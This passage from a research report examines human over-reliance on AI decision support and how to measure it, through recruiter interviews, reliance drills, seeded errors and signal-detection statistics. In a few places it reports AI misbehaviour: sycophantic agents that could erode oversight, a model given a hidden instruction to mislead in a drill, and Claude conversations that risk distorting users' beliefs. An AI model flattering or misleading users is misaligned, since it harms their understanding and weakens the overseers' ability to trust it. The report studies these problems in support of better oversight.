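One recruitment director said his company did not use AI for "real decisions". Yet an AI system transcribed his team's conversations with hiring managers and turned them into interview questions and scoring criteria, with little further editing. His staff once used a set of these criteria without reviewing it properly. Nobody noticed item seven, and they found out too late that they were scoring candidates on something they had never asked about.

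Another recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but he said people very rarely looked at them. A third said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it.

She had a point, since people can control a process by setting its rules. But to do that, she would need to know what the rules do in practice, and she would learn little about the agent's mistakes if she rarely checked its choices. If it rejected a good candidate, for example, she would probably never hear of that person again.

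Some recruiters also had little choice about using AI. Their employers asked for it or made it a company goal, and applicants using AI sent more applications than recruiters could easily read. In response, many recruiters relied more on gut instinct and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture. This gave them back some control but may have made hiring less fair, because judgements of cultural fit can hide bias.

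The study can't show how much AI changed hiring, because Surati and colleagues did not compare decisions made with and without it. A recruiter might have written similar criteria alone. They also interviewed only people who used generative AI, and relied on what participants remembered and chose to tell them. The interviews still show that recruiters' sense of control is poor evidence of their influence, because recruiters who felt in control also described leaving important judgements to AI.

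### Do AI agents weaken their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents. They argue that because an agent does the planning and searching, the user who approves its actions gets less practice in weighing evidence and keeping track of the situation. The user then becomes worse at judging the agent's plans and approves more of them without careful thought.

The interviews with developers and the Polish colonoscopy study give some support to parts of this argument. The paper also cites a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. But endoscopists and essay writers do not supervise agents, and lower brain connectivity does not establish a lasting loss of ability. The paper therefore infers from other kinds of work that supervising agents causes lasting skill loss. The evidence also fits a narrower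 claim, that people lose skills they stop practising, whether or not they oversee anything.

The last step of the argument is more speculative. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim plans, training could teach agents to produce more of them, which would make careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. They cite evidence that users prefer sycophantic models, and a study of conversations with Claude in which users rated exchanges favourably even when these had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings show that approval can be a poor measure of quality, but not that approvals from tired overseers have made agents harder to supervise. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on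 approvals from rested and tired reviewers.

Bengio and colleagues also regard it as highly speculative that weaker decision-making skills could impair human oversight of AI across critical sectors.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that alignment methods based on human ratings inherit the raters' weaknesses.

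### Responsibility without control

Organisations often keep a person in charge so that somebody answers for the result. But Faas and colleagues warn that overseers may end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence. An administrator in the radiation study said, "If I'm responsible when AI fails, I need veto power without retaliation."

It seems unfair to blame operators for a decision if they could not have known it was wrong or had no realistic way to change it. In the earlier illustration, the radiologist recognised 22 false alarms but had time to reject only ten. She can answer for how she chose those ten. The hospital, which set the workload, should answer for the other twelve unless she could have raised the problem and didn't. It seems fairer to blame a recruiter who has time to read a transcript and decides not to, because he could have found the mistake.

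Removing all responsibility from operators could make matters worse. Researchers who study older forms of automation have proposed greater accountability as a remedy for automation bias, since people may check more carefully when they must answer for the result. This can work only if operators can act on what they find.

Operators also need influence over the result, not just freedom in how they work. Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors mostly felt autonomous in this task but were unsure whether their corrections mattered, and the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Changes to the interface helped them choose which conversations to review and share their work with colleagues, but did not remove this uncertainty. The study was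 small and the stakes were low, but in a hospital, people with as little influence could be blamed for serious harm.

### How support can enlarge autonomy

Decision support can also give operators more control over their work. Delegating routine tasks can free their attention for decisions that need judgement, and AI can make specialist knowledge easier to access. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates, though she admitted that proper training would have taught her much more. Another used it to learn Excel and could then write one kind of formula by herself. The second recruiter's gain is more secure because she can still use what she learned when the AI is unavailable.

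Whether the time AI saves gives operators more autonomy depends on who decides how to use it. Participants in the radiation study wanted to spend some of it on manual practice and on reviewing each other's work, and one already drew up at least one plan a week without the AI. An administrator told Ehsan and colleagues that the hospital's board wanted a 20% rise in productivity. If all the time saved goes to extra cases, operators will have no more freedom to question the system than before.

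## How can over-reliance be measured and monitored in live work?

Some recruiters who felt fully in control had left important judgements to AI, so asking operators whether they over-rely on it is a weak test. An employer could count how often operators accept the system's output, but a high rate may only mean that the system is usually right. To identify over-reliance in a particular decision, an investigator needs to know what the person would have concluded alone, what the AI recommended and which answer was correct. Researchers can establish all three in an experiment, but in live work at least one is usually missing.

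### Why trust surveys and agreement rates mislead

Surveys predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425, r² ≈ 0.18). Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A hospital that used such a survey to choose radiologists for retraining would overlook many who follow the software closely. The survey also couldn't distinguish people who follow good advice from those who follow bad advice. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

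Two common behavioural measures, the agreement rate and the switch fraction, are limited because they ignore whether the AI's advice was correct. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist classifies 100 X-rays as normal or abnormal, first alone and then with software. She is right on 65 when working alone, and the software alone is right on 80.

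| Her first answer | Software | Films | What she does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Gives way on 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 24 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

She ends with 83 correct answers, more than she or the software got alone. She changed her answer on 30 films, and her final answers match the software's on 85.

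Now suppose two colleagues give the same first answers and also switch on 30 films each. One switches on exactly the 30 films where the software is right and finishes with 95 correct answers. The other switches on all 15 films where the software is wrong and only 15 of the 30 where it is right, and finishes with 65 correct answers, no better than without the software. All three radiologists have an agreement rate of 85% and a switch fraction of 30%.

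### Comparing the first answer with the final one

The most direct measure of over-reliance uses only the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, because those are the cases where over-reliance could do harm. The first radiologist switched to the AI's answer on 6 of these 15 films, so her over-reliance rate is 40%. Her over-reliance is hard to see in her final accuracy of 83%, because she gained 24 correct answers from the AI and lost only six.

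Researchers often report the same information as two rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

The radiologist's relative self-reliance is 9/15, or 60%, and her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%. Both calculations exclude the 55 films on which she and the software initially agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that these cases give no information about reliance, because a person who keeps an answer that the AI shares may or may not have considered the advice.

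The broader definition counts all acceptance of incorrect advice. By that definition, the radiologist over-relied on the software for 11 of the 20 films it got wrong, or 55%, including five she would have misread anyway. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this definition. Readers comparing published rates therefore need to check the denominators first, because the same radiologist could score 6% (of all films), 40% or 55%.

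It also helps to know how well she could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best performance anyone could reach by combining the information in the person's own prediction with the information in the AI's. If the radiologist had sided with the software in every disagreement, she would have been right on 80 films. She was right on 83, so she recognised some of its mistakes. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would have given 95. Of the 12 films she lost, six were due to over-reliance and six to under-reliance.

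A single score that combines accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can hide a failure to catch wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. A product team that tracked only the overall score might mistakenly take it as evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

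With the first-answer method, even a test of 100 films yields only 15 that bear on over-reliance. If the reader fails on 6 of those 15, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 64%. Asking for a first answer may also make people less willing to change it. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for one, but much of the software in daily use shows its result immediately.

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer by hiding the software's result on a random selection of films. In the example, on films that the software gets wrong, the radiologist is right 75% of the time when she works alone and 45% when she sees its result. The drop of 30 points is 40% of the 75% she gets right alone, the same rate as before. This method gives only an average, so it can't identify the individual films on which she deferred. It would also understate over-reliance if a wrong result sometimes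 prompted her to look again and correct a mistake of her own.

Published over-reliance rates are a poor benchmark for a particular workplace. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online workers, and about a third of the studies used simulated AI. A hospital that wants to know how often its own radiologists over-rely on AI has to measure it.

### Measuring reliance in open-ended work

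A language model rarely gives one answer that a person can accept or reject. A doctor who uses one to draft a letter may keep its diagnosis, rewrite its advice and ask for a shorter version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring adoption at several levels, for example with the edit distance between the AI's draft and the final text. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by text length. They also suggest recording whether users open the sources and, where no answer is clearly correct, checking later whether users achieved what they wanted. Edit distance alone can't distinguish a doctor who checks a good draft thoroughly from one who doesn't read it, since both will leave it unchanged.

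Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands to the AI. Software divides a recording of the person's screen and keystrokes into steps, and a language model estimates the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same goals without AI. If n is the number of steps in the actual work and m the number in the imagined version without AI, then

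offloading score = (m − n) / m.

A developer who finishes in 60 steps what would otherwise have taken 100 has a score of 0.4.

To test the measure, the researchers asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Simpler measures did not clearly separate the groups. The share of the final code that came from AI was 15.2% in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group (p = 0.072), and the developers' ratings of their mental load were almost the same. The one-hour group also reused AI output directly more often (25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9%).

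This test assumes that time pressure increases reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues consider that well established, but the experiments with pathologists and others gave mixed results. The score also weights all steps equally, although choosing a database design takes more thought than renaming a file. The imagined version describes an average person, so it can't establish what this particular developer would have done. The test also requires software that records every keystroke, which few employees would welcome.

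A high offloading score does not by itself show over-reliance. After the task, the developers answered ten questions about how their own code worked. Those with higher offloading scores understood it slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The relationship was much stronger (−0.440) when the researchers excluded a group who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Several people in that group had used AI to build features they didn't know how to build themselves. Excluding people after seeing their results makes the stronger correlation less trustworthy. Still, a manager who sets a maximum score could penalise people like these who are learning.

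### Separating skill from caution

A radiologist who starts calling more films abnormal will raise both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, even if she sees no better than before. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, separates skill from caution with a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.645 and 91.1% becomes about 1.348. A person who flags problem cases and problem-free cases at the same rate has a d′ of 0. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the two apart.

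Gan and Gan illustrate this with an imaginary organisation whose reviewers use an automated checker to help find errors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they detect 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it. Their d′ is therefore 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 with the checker and 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 without it. If their false-alarm rate without the checker rises to 20%, they detect 78.9% of errors, but their d′ is still 1.645. A manager who tracked only the hit rate would mistake the reviewers' greater readiness to flag items for a gain in skill.

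The same calculation can reveal deference. When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up. The reviewers' squared d′ is 8.96 with the checker and 2.71 without it, so the checker adds 6.25, which is what a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should add. Suppose a test of the checker alone confirms that its d′ is 2.5, but reviewers who use it detect only 83% of errors. Their squared d′ would be about 6.8, well below the expected 8.96. They may be deferring to the checker and ignoring their own evidence. It is also possible that the reviewers and the checker tend to miss the same errors, or that the checker reports only pass or fail, which gives reviewers less information than it has.

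To run such a test, an organisation specifies the error it cares about, such as missing a small tumour behind a rib. It then collects cases the staff have not seen, and independent experts establish the correct answers. Each staff member works through comparable cases with and without the AI, and the organisation records false alarms as well as misses. The cases should resemble those staff would face if the AI failed in live work. If the AI is most likely to fail on unfamiliar material, a test on routine X-rays will overstate how well the staff would cope.

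These tests need many cases. In Gan and Gan's illustration, with 100 cases containing an error and 100 without, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so a true value of 1.645 could easily be measured as anything between about 1.2 and 2.1. Using 400 error-free cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra cases help because a 5% false-alarm rate produces only about five false alarms in 100, too few to estimate the rate well. The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally in cases with and without errors, and a different index is needed when it doesn't.

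### Override and review-time logs

Decision-support software can record what it recommended, what the operator decided and how long the case stayed open. These logs cover every case and cost little, but they don't record whether the decision was right.

Override rates are more useful when the employer also knows how often the AI is wrong. If an audit finds errors in 20% of the software's results and a radiologist overrides only 3%, she must be accepting wrong results in at least 17% of cases. The true figure may be higher, because some of her overrides may be mistakes too. This doesn't prove over-reliance, since she might have misread those films without the software. To help find out, a second reader could examine a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the software's result.

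Review times can reveal decisions made too quickly for anyone to have checked them. A radiologist who closes a film after four seconds has probably not compared it with last year's. A longer time is harder to interpret, because she may have been studying the film or answering the phone. Logs of whether she opened the earlier film are better evidence, though she may have opened it without looking carefully.

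Monitoring can also change what it measures. Staff who know their manager watches review times may leave films open longer, and a target for overrides would encourage them to reject correct results. Logs are most useful for finding sudden changes or unusual patterns worth investigating.

### A reliance drill in healthcare

An organisation can test for over-reliance by secretly making AI advice worse and observing whether operators still follow it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose these exercises in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. Bengio and colleagues list the drills, along with periodic tests of employees, among the suggested ways to monitor over-reliance. In one of Hunter and colleagues' scenarios, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails, and a busy doctor may be tempted to send the drafts without reading them properly.

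The hospital first chooses an error to put in the draft. Doctors generally give reliable medical information, so any error that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than what the doctor would have written. For example, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask about ibuprofen for a headache. The normal draft advises against it because of the risk of bleeding, while the altered one says it is safe. The error should not be so obvious that everyone notices it, or so obscure that the drill tests specialist knowledge.

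Staff can introduce errors by altering the draft by hand or by giving the language model a hidden instruction to mislead. In a demonstration by Hunter and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini usually answered a question about a heart sound correctly, but with such an instruction it named the wrong condition and gave a convincing reason. Producing errors this way takes little effort, but a clinician would still need to check each one, because the model might write something trivial or far more dangerous than intended.

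The next step is a risk assessment. The hospital sets up its email system to block altered drafts from being sent, and lets doctors suspend the drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. Hunter and colleagues consider the remaining risk relatively low, because most such emails are not urgent. But a doctor might still read the altered draft and phone the patient instead, or remember the false statement when the next patient asks. The hospital therefore needs to correct the error as soon as the drill ends, whether or not the doctor tried to send the email.

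The drill then runs during ordinary work, without warning, in perhaps one email out of every thousand. A doctor who corrects or reports the mistake passes. If a doctor tries to send the draft uncorrected, the system blocks it and flags the doctor as potentially over-reliant. The flag is tentative because a doctor who didn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact would also fail. Asking the doctor a similar question later, without an AI draft, would help to separate over-reliance from a gap in knowledge.

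After a drill, the hospital checks that no patient received the false information and looks for less visible harm. Doctors may become anxious if they think their employer could trick them at any moment. They may start to reject good drafts, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Some may switch to online AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose and the value of correct AI advice. The hospital could also tell doctors in advance that drills take place, without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone for a single failure.

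After a failure, the system first notifies the doctor of the mistake. A doctor who keeps failing may take a course on checking AI output. If many doctors fail, the workload or the software is probably the cause, and the hospital may have to redesign the process or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

Some work is too dangerous for live drills. Hunter and colleagues give the example of nuclear command and control, where drills should take place only in a separate training environment. People may be more alert in training than at work, which would make the results less realistic.

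Companies already run a similar exercise when they send employees fake phishing emails to test whether they can recognise them. The comparison is imperfect because an employee can treat every unexpected email with suspicion with little inconvenience, but a doctor whose hospital has told her to use an AI assistant would lose most of the assistant's benefit if she distrusted every draft.

Hunter and colleagues present no results from real drills. They suggest a trial with at least about 150 medical students, who would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions either alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the drills work, students who had them should follow bad advice less often without rejecting good advice more often. The trial would last about an hour, so it couldn't show whether the effect lasts through months of routine work or how repeated drills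 affect morale.

### Seeded errors and how many a test needs

The altered email is a seeded error, a known mistake planted to see whether operators catch it. An organisation can seed the work itself as well as the AI's advice. A hospital might add an old film with a confirmed tumour to a radiologist's queue and let the software label it normal. Many dangerous failures are omissions, which a drill containing only false statements would never test. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to check whether their tests detect them.

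In live work, the correct answer is usually unknown. Seeding errors provides known answers, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the earlier illustration, about one unmarked film in 680 showed a tumour. If the hospital plants a tumour in one film out of 20, radiologists may learn to search more carefully than they otherwise would. That is good for patients, but the measured miss rate would then be lower than the true rate in a department that does not plant tumours.

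Small tests give very rough results. For a miss rate p and n seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If operators miss 30% of 20 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%. With 200 seeded errors, the margin is about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors. A doctor who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

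If one email in a thousand is altered as a drill, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day gets one about every 20 working days. Collecting 20 results for that doctor takes almost two years, while twenty such doctors together produce 200 results in less than a year. Rare drills can therefore estimate a department's miss rate, but they are a poor basis for judging individuals. The margin of error for a department is somewhat wider than the formula suggests, because several results from one careless doctor carry less information than the same number from different people.

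Comparing two periods requires still more data. With 200 errors in each period and a miss rate near 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so a rise from 30% to 35% could easily be due to chance.

### Sessions without AI and repeated skill tests

Seeded errors show whether people catch mistakes while the AI is running. The organisation has to switch the AI off to find out how well they would manage without it.

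A hospital can have radiologists work without the AI on randomly chosen days or for randomly chosen cases. The choice should be random because radiologists who decide for themselves might pick quiet days or easy films. Unlike a classroom test, these sessions also show whether the department can keep up with its workload without the AI. Their main drawback is that patients lose the benefit of the AI. The hospital can reduce this loss by running the software in the background and showing its result after the radiologist has recorded an answer. It then has a first answer, the AI's advice and a final answer for real patients. It can calculate over-reliance from these once the correct diagnosis is known, which may take years when neither the radiologist nor the software finds disease.

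Repeated skill tests use cases with known answers, so changes in the mix of patients can't affect the result. Each test needs new cases of similar difficulty, because people remember old ones. A test can also miss the most important problem, because endoscopists who have stopped searching the colon carefully in daily work may search carefully when they know they are being scored. If a department's test scores are stable but its detection falls in sessions without AI, the problem may be attention or effort. If both fall, lost skill is more likely. Without false-alarm rates, though, either pattern could reflect a change in how readily endoscopists report a finding.

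### Incident reports and assistant conversations

Incident reports can reveal failures that the organisation didn't foresee and can then use as seeded errors, but they can't provide a rate of over-reliance. A useful report records what the AI displayed, what other evidence the operator could see and what the operator looked at.

AI companies can look for signs of dependence across far more interactions than any employer could. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. Software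 also grouped and summarised the conversations so researchers could study patterns without reading individual transcripts.

Anthropic, which ran the study, estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe reliance or dependency, such as a user who said they couldn't get through the day without the AI. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in around 8%, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

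These figures depend on how well a model rates conversations. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. The model rated the potential for distorted beliefs as moderate in about 1 in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe. If it misrated one in five moderate conversations as severe, the severe count would roughly double, even though each of those ratings would be off by only one level.

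The method also provides little evidence about trained operators. The screening step removes most of the technical work in which a developer might accept faulty code without reading it. The researchers don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see reality accurately or act on their values. They could analyse only single transcripts, so they usually didn't know what users did next and measured the potential for harm more than actual harm. They did find signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and they regard that figure as a lower bound.

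Satisfaction scores reveal only some of these problems. Users' approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. An employer that judges an assistant by its ratings could therefore fail to notice that the assistant has misled people.

A hospital or law firm could apply the same technique to its own assistant, with categories suited to its work, such as accepting a diagnosis without asking for the evidence. It would have to check the ratings against human judgement and link them to outcomes. Employees would have good reason to ask who can read their conversations with the assistant. Independent researchers have a more basic problem because, according to Bengio and colleagues, their access to real interaction data is limited.

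### Telling a trend from a change in the cases or the AI

A miss rate can rise because cases get harder, even if operators perform as well as before. Suppose radiologists miss 10% of easy tumours and 50% of hard ones. If 20% of tumours are hard, they miss 18% overall. If the share of hard tumours rises to 40%, they miss 26%, although they read each type as well as before. The hospital can remove this effect by tracking miss rates separately for easy and hard tumours, if it can measure difficulty. That can be difficult when records are incomplete. In the Polish colonoscopy study, many patients' records gave no reason for the examination.

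Updates to the AI can make override rates misleading. Radiologists who override 15% of results one year and 8% the next may be growing complacent, or the software may have become more accurate. An organisation can check by testing each new version without operators on a fixed set of cases and recording which version operators used. Even the rate at which people follow wrong advice can rise without an increase in over-reliance, because better software makes fewer obvious mistakes and the errors that remain are harder to catch. Using seeded errors of constant difficulty avoids this problem. Regularly testing the AI on current work can also reveal a drop in accuracy before anyone notices a fault.

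Anthropic faced this difficulty with its own data. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the company can't tell why. Users may have become more willing to hand over personal decisions, or different people may have been giving feedback. Or better models may have produced fewer simple failures to complain about, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of rated conversations.

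Comparison groups make it easier to tell whether the AI is causing a decline in unaided skill. In a staggered rollout (a "stepped-wedge design"), every site eventually receives the AI, in random order. Suppose 12 clinics draw lots, and three start using the software each quarter, beginning in January. At the end of June, three clinics have used it for six months, three for three months and six not at all. Staff at all 12 take the same unaided test every quarter. An easier test or a seasonal change in the work should affect all the clinics. If scores fall only where staff have used the software, and fall furthest where they have used it longest, the software is the most likely cause.

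The design suits organisations that don't want to deny anyone the AI permanently, but it has weaknesses. More clinics have the software in later months, so the analysis must account for calendar time. The comparison with clinics that have no AI ends in October, when the last three start, and skill may take longer than that to fade. Staff who move between clinics can carry habits from one to another. If the supplier updates the software in July, clinics that start after that never use the old version, and researchers may confuse the effect of the update with that of the starting date.

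Gan and Gan propose this design for teams that check work with automated tools, and they would add regular tests with the tool switched off. They warn that chance variation in test scores can make skill seem to fade faster than it does, which is another case of regression to the mean. Researchers can correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to estimate the random error in the other.

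A staggered rollout can show that the AI caused a decline in skill, but not how. Gan and Gan suggest also giving randomly chosen teams extra training to replace the practice they have lost. If those teams keep their skill while the others decline, lost practice is the likely reason. If the trained teams decline too, the training may have taught them too little, so researchers would need to measure what people learned as well as the hours they attended.

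## How are hazard, exposure and vulnerability assessed for this risk?

A hospital may find that its radiologists accept half of the wrong "Normal" labels planted in a test. To estimate how many patients this will harm, the hospital also needs to know how often the software is wrong, how many patients it screens and how well the department copes without it. Disaster researchers group such questions under hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and several groups have applied this method to AI.

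### From volcanoes to AI

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, use a volcano to explain the three components. The hazard is the source of potential harm, here the eruption, including how strong and how frequent eruptions are. Exposure covers the people, buildings and other assets that an eruption would reach. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm, so a town with shelters and an evacuation plan is less vulnerable than one without. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk, as when a volcano erupts on an island with no people or property.

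Separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful mainly because each can be reduced in different ways. Nobody can stop a volcanic eruption, but a government can refuse building permits near the crater, which reduces exposure, or build shelters, which reduces vulnerability. When the hazard is a technology, governments can sometimes remove it, as several countries did when they banned asbestos.

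Whether hazard, exposure or vulnerability causes the most concern depends on the AI system. A skin cancer detector poses a serious hazard because a wrong diagnosis can be fatal. A single video recommendation does little harm, but exposure is high because the recommender reaches almost everyone on a popular platform. Social robots for children or older adults usually have few users and make mild mistakes, so Zanotti and colleagues see the users' vulnerability as the main concern.

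The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Zanotti and colleagues consider this insufficient for assessing and reducing the risks of AI. For example, two hospitals might miss the same number of cancers, with equally serious consequences. One has poor software and careful radiologists, while the other has good software whose output nobody checks. The risk is the same under the Act's definition, but the first hospital needs better software and the second needs better checking.

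Analysing a risk by hazard, exposure and vulnerability is compatible with defining it by probability and severity. A hospital can use the three components to explain where its figures for probability and severity come from.

### The formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the relationship as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard here means both how severe the hazard is and how common it is. Their paper is mainly about threats to humanity's future, but they illustrate the formula with everyday risks. A driver can reduce the risk of a car crash by driving more slowly (hazard), choosing less dangerous roads (exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (vulnerability). They also give a longer version for the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it:

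risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula "notional" and explain that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. The division sign is best read the same way, as indicating that risk falls when people can cope better. Nobody has measured the components in units that would make the result meaningful. If a hospital rates each one from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings, a score of 24 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 12, because the ratings only show order, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much larger than the step from 4 to 5.

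### The components of over-reliance

The formula is most useful for decision support when assessors treat wrong or missing advice as the hazard. They need to know how often each kind of mistake occurs and how much harm it can do, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

With a language model, the assessor also needs to know how often it guesses when it does not know the answer. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 medical questions correctly. On the other ten, one model declines to answer nine times and gives one wrong answer, while the other gives ten wrong answers. The guess rate is

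wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined answers),

which is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second. A doctor who gets no answer knows that she has to look elsewhere, but a confident wrong answer may end her search. A low guess rate has a cost too, because she needs the time and skill to answer the declined questions herself. The rate may also differ between a public test and the questions her own hospital asks.

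Exposure is the number of decisions and people the advice reaches. It depends on the type of mistake, since a missed diagnosis can harm only patients who have the disease, and only healthy patients can receive a false alarm. Exposure can grow without a formal decision. For example, a hospital may buy a language model to draft letters and find a year later that doctors use it to check drug doses. Zanotti and colleagues point out that general-purpose systems have too many possible uses for anyone to list all the hazards in advance. They suggest restricting such systems in areas where mistakes could be fatal, such as medical diagnosis.

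Vulnerability is the chance that the operator fails to catch wrong advice, which a hospital can estimate by deliberately inserting errors into the AI's advice. This describes only the operator, but the patient suffers the harm, so a fuller assessment would include what happens after the operator misses an error. For example, a patient whose doctor arranges another X-ray in three months is less vulnerable than one who never comes back.

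Capacity is the skill and time available to manage without the AI. Zanotti and colleagues note that some disaster researchers treat capacity as a fourth component, but that most consider it part of vulnerability. For decision support there is good reason to separate them, because they matter in different situations and a department can handle one situation well and the other badly. Vulnerability matters when the AI is running and gives bad advice that looks normal, while capacity matters when the AI is off or everyone knows it is wrong.

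### A year at two clinics

These invented figures show how the components work together. Two clinics each see 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 have a disease. For simplicity, the example assumes that operators never dismiss a correct warning. Clinic A's AI misses 40 of the 500, and the operators catch half of these, so 20 patients go undiagnosed. Clinic B's AI is better and misses 20, but its operators rarely see it fail and catch two of its mistakes, so 18 patients go undiagnosed.

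In this narrow case, real multiplication works, because each rate applies to the group left by the one before:

undiagnosed patients = patients with the disease × AI's miss rate × operators' miss rate

Clinic A: 500 × 0.08 × 0.50 = 20

Clinic B: 500 × 0.04 × 0.90 = 18

Clinic B's AI makes half as many mistakes as Clinic A's, but Clinic B misses only 10% fewer patients. If Clinic A bought the better AI and assumed its operators would still catch half of the mistakes, it would expect to miss 10 patients. If its operators then came to catch as few of the mistakes as Clinic B's do, it would miss 18.

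Now suppose both clinics lose their AI for two weeks. About 19 patients with the disease come in during that time. Clinic A's operators miss 20% of them when working alone, and Clinic B's miss 40%, because they have had less practice.

| Undiagnosed patients | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks with AI | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| 2 weeks without AI | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Whole year | 23.1 | 25.0 |

Clinic B does better in a year without an outage, but worse in a year with one this long. The two clinics would miss the same number if the outage lasted about a week. A comparison that covers only normal operation therefore favours Clinic B, while the result of one that includes failures depends on how long the AI is likely to be unavailable.

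The outage also shows why readers should not take the division sign literally. Unaided skill has no effect on the 50-week figures in this calculation. It determines the number of patients missed in a separate group, which has to be added to the other missed patients.

Capacity includes time as well as skill. About 385 patients visit each clinic in two weeks. If operators need six minutes per patient with the AI and nine without it, they can see only about 256 patients in the same working hours during the outage. The other 128 or so have to wait, including about six with the disease. The table is calculated as if operators see every patient, so it understates the harm unless the clinic can bring in extra staff or send patients elsewhere.

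Operators' unaided performance also helps explain why they fail to catch the AI's mistakes. Clinic B's operators find 60% of diseased patients when working alone. If the 20 patients the AI misses are no harder to diagnose than others, operators should catch about 12 of them. They catch two, so roughly ten of the remaining misses are due to over-reliance and eight to limited skill. For Clinic A, the same calculation gives 12 misses due to over-reliance and eight due to limited skill. These figures probably overstate over-reliance, because the patients an AI misses are often difficult for people too.

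The example leaves out false alarms. If Clinic B's AI also sent far fewer patients for unnecessary tests, the clinic could reasonably accept two more missed diagnoses in a bad year, depending on how serious the disease is.

### Is over-reliance a hazard or a vulnerability?

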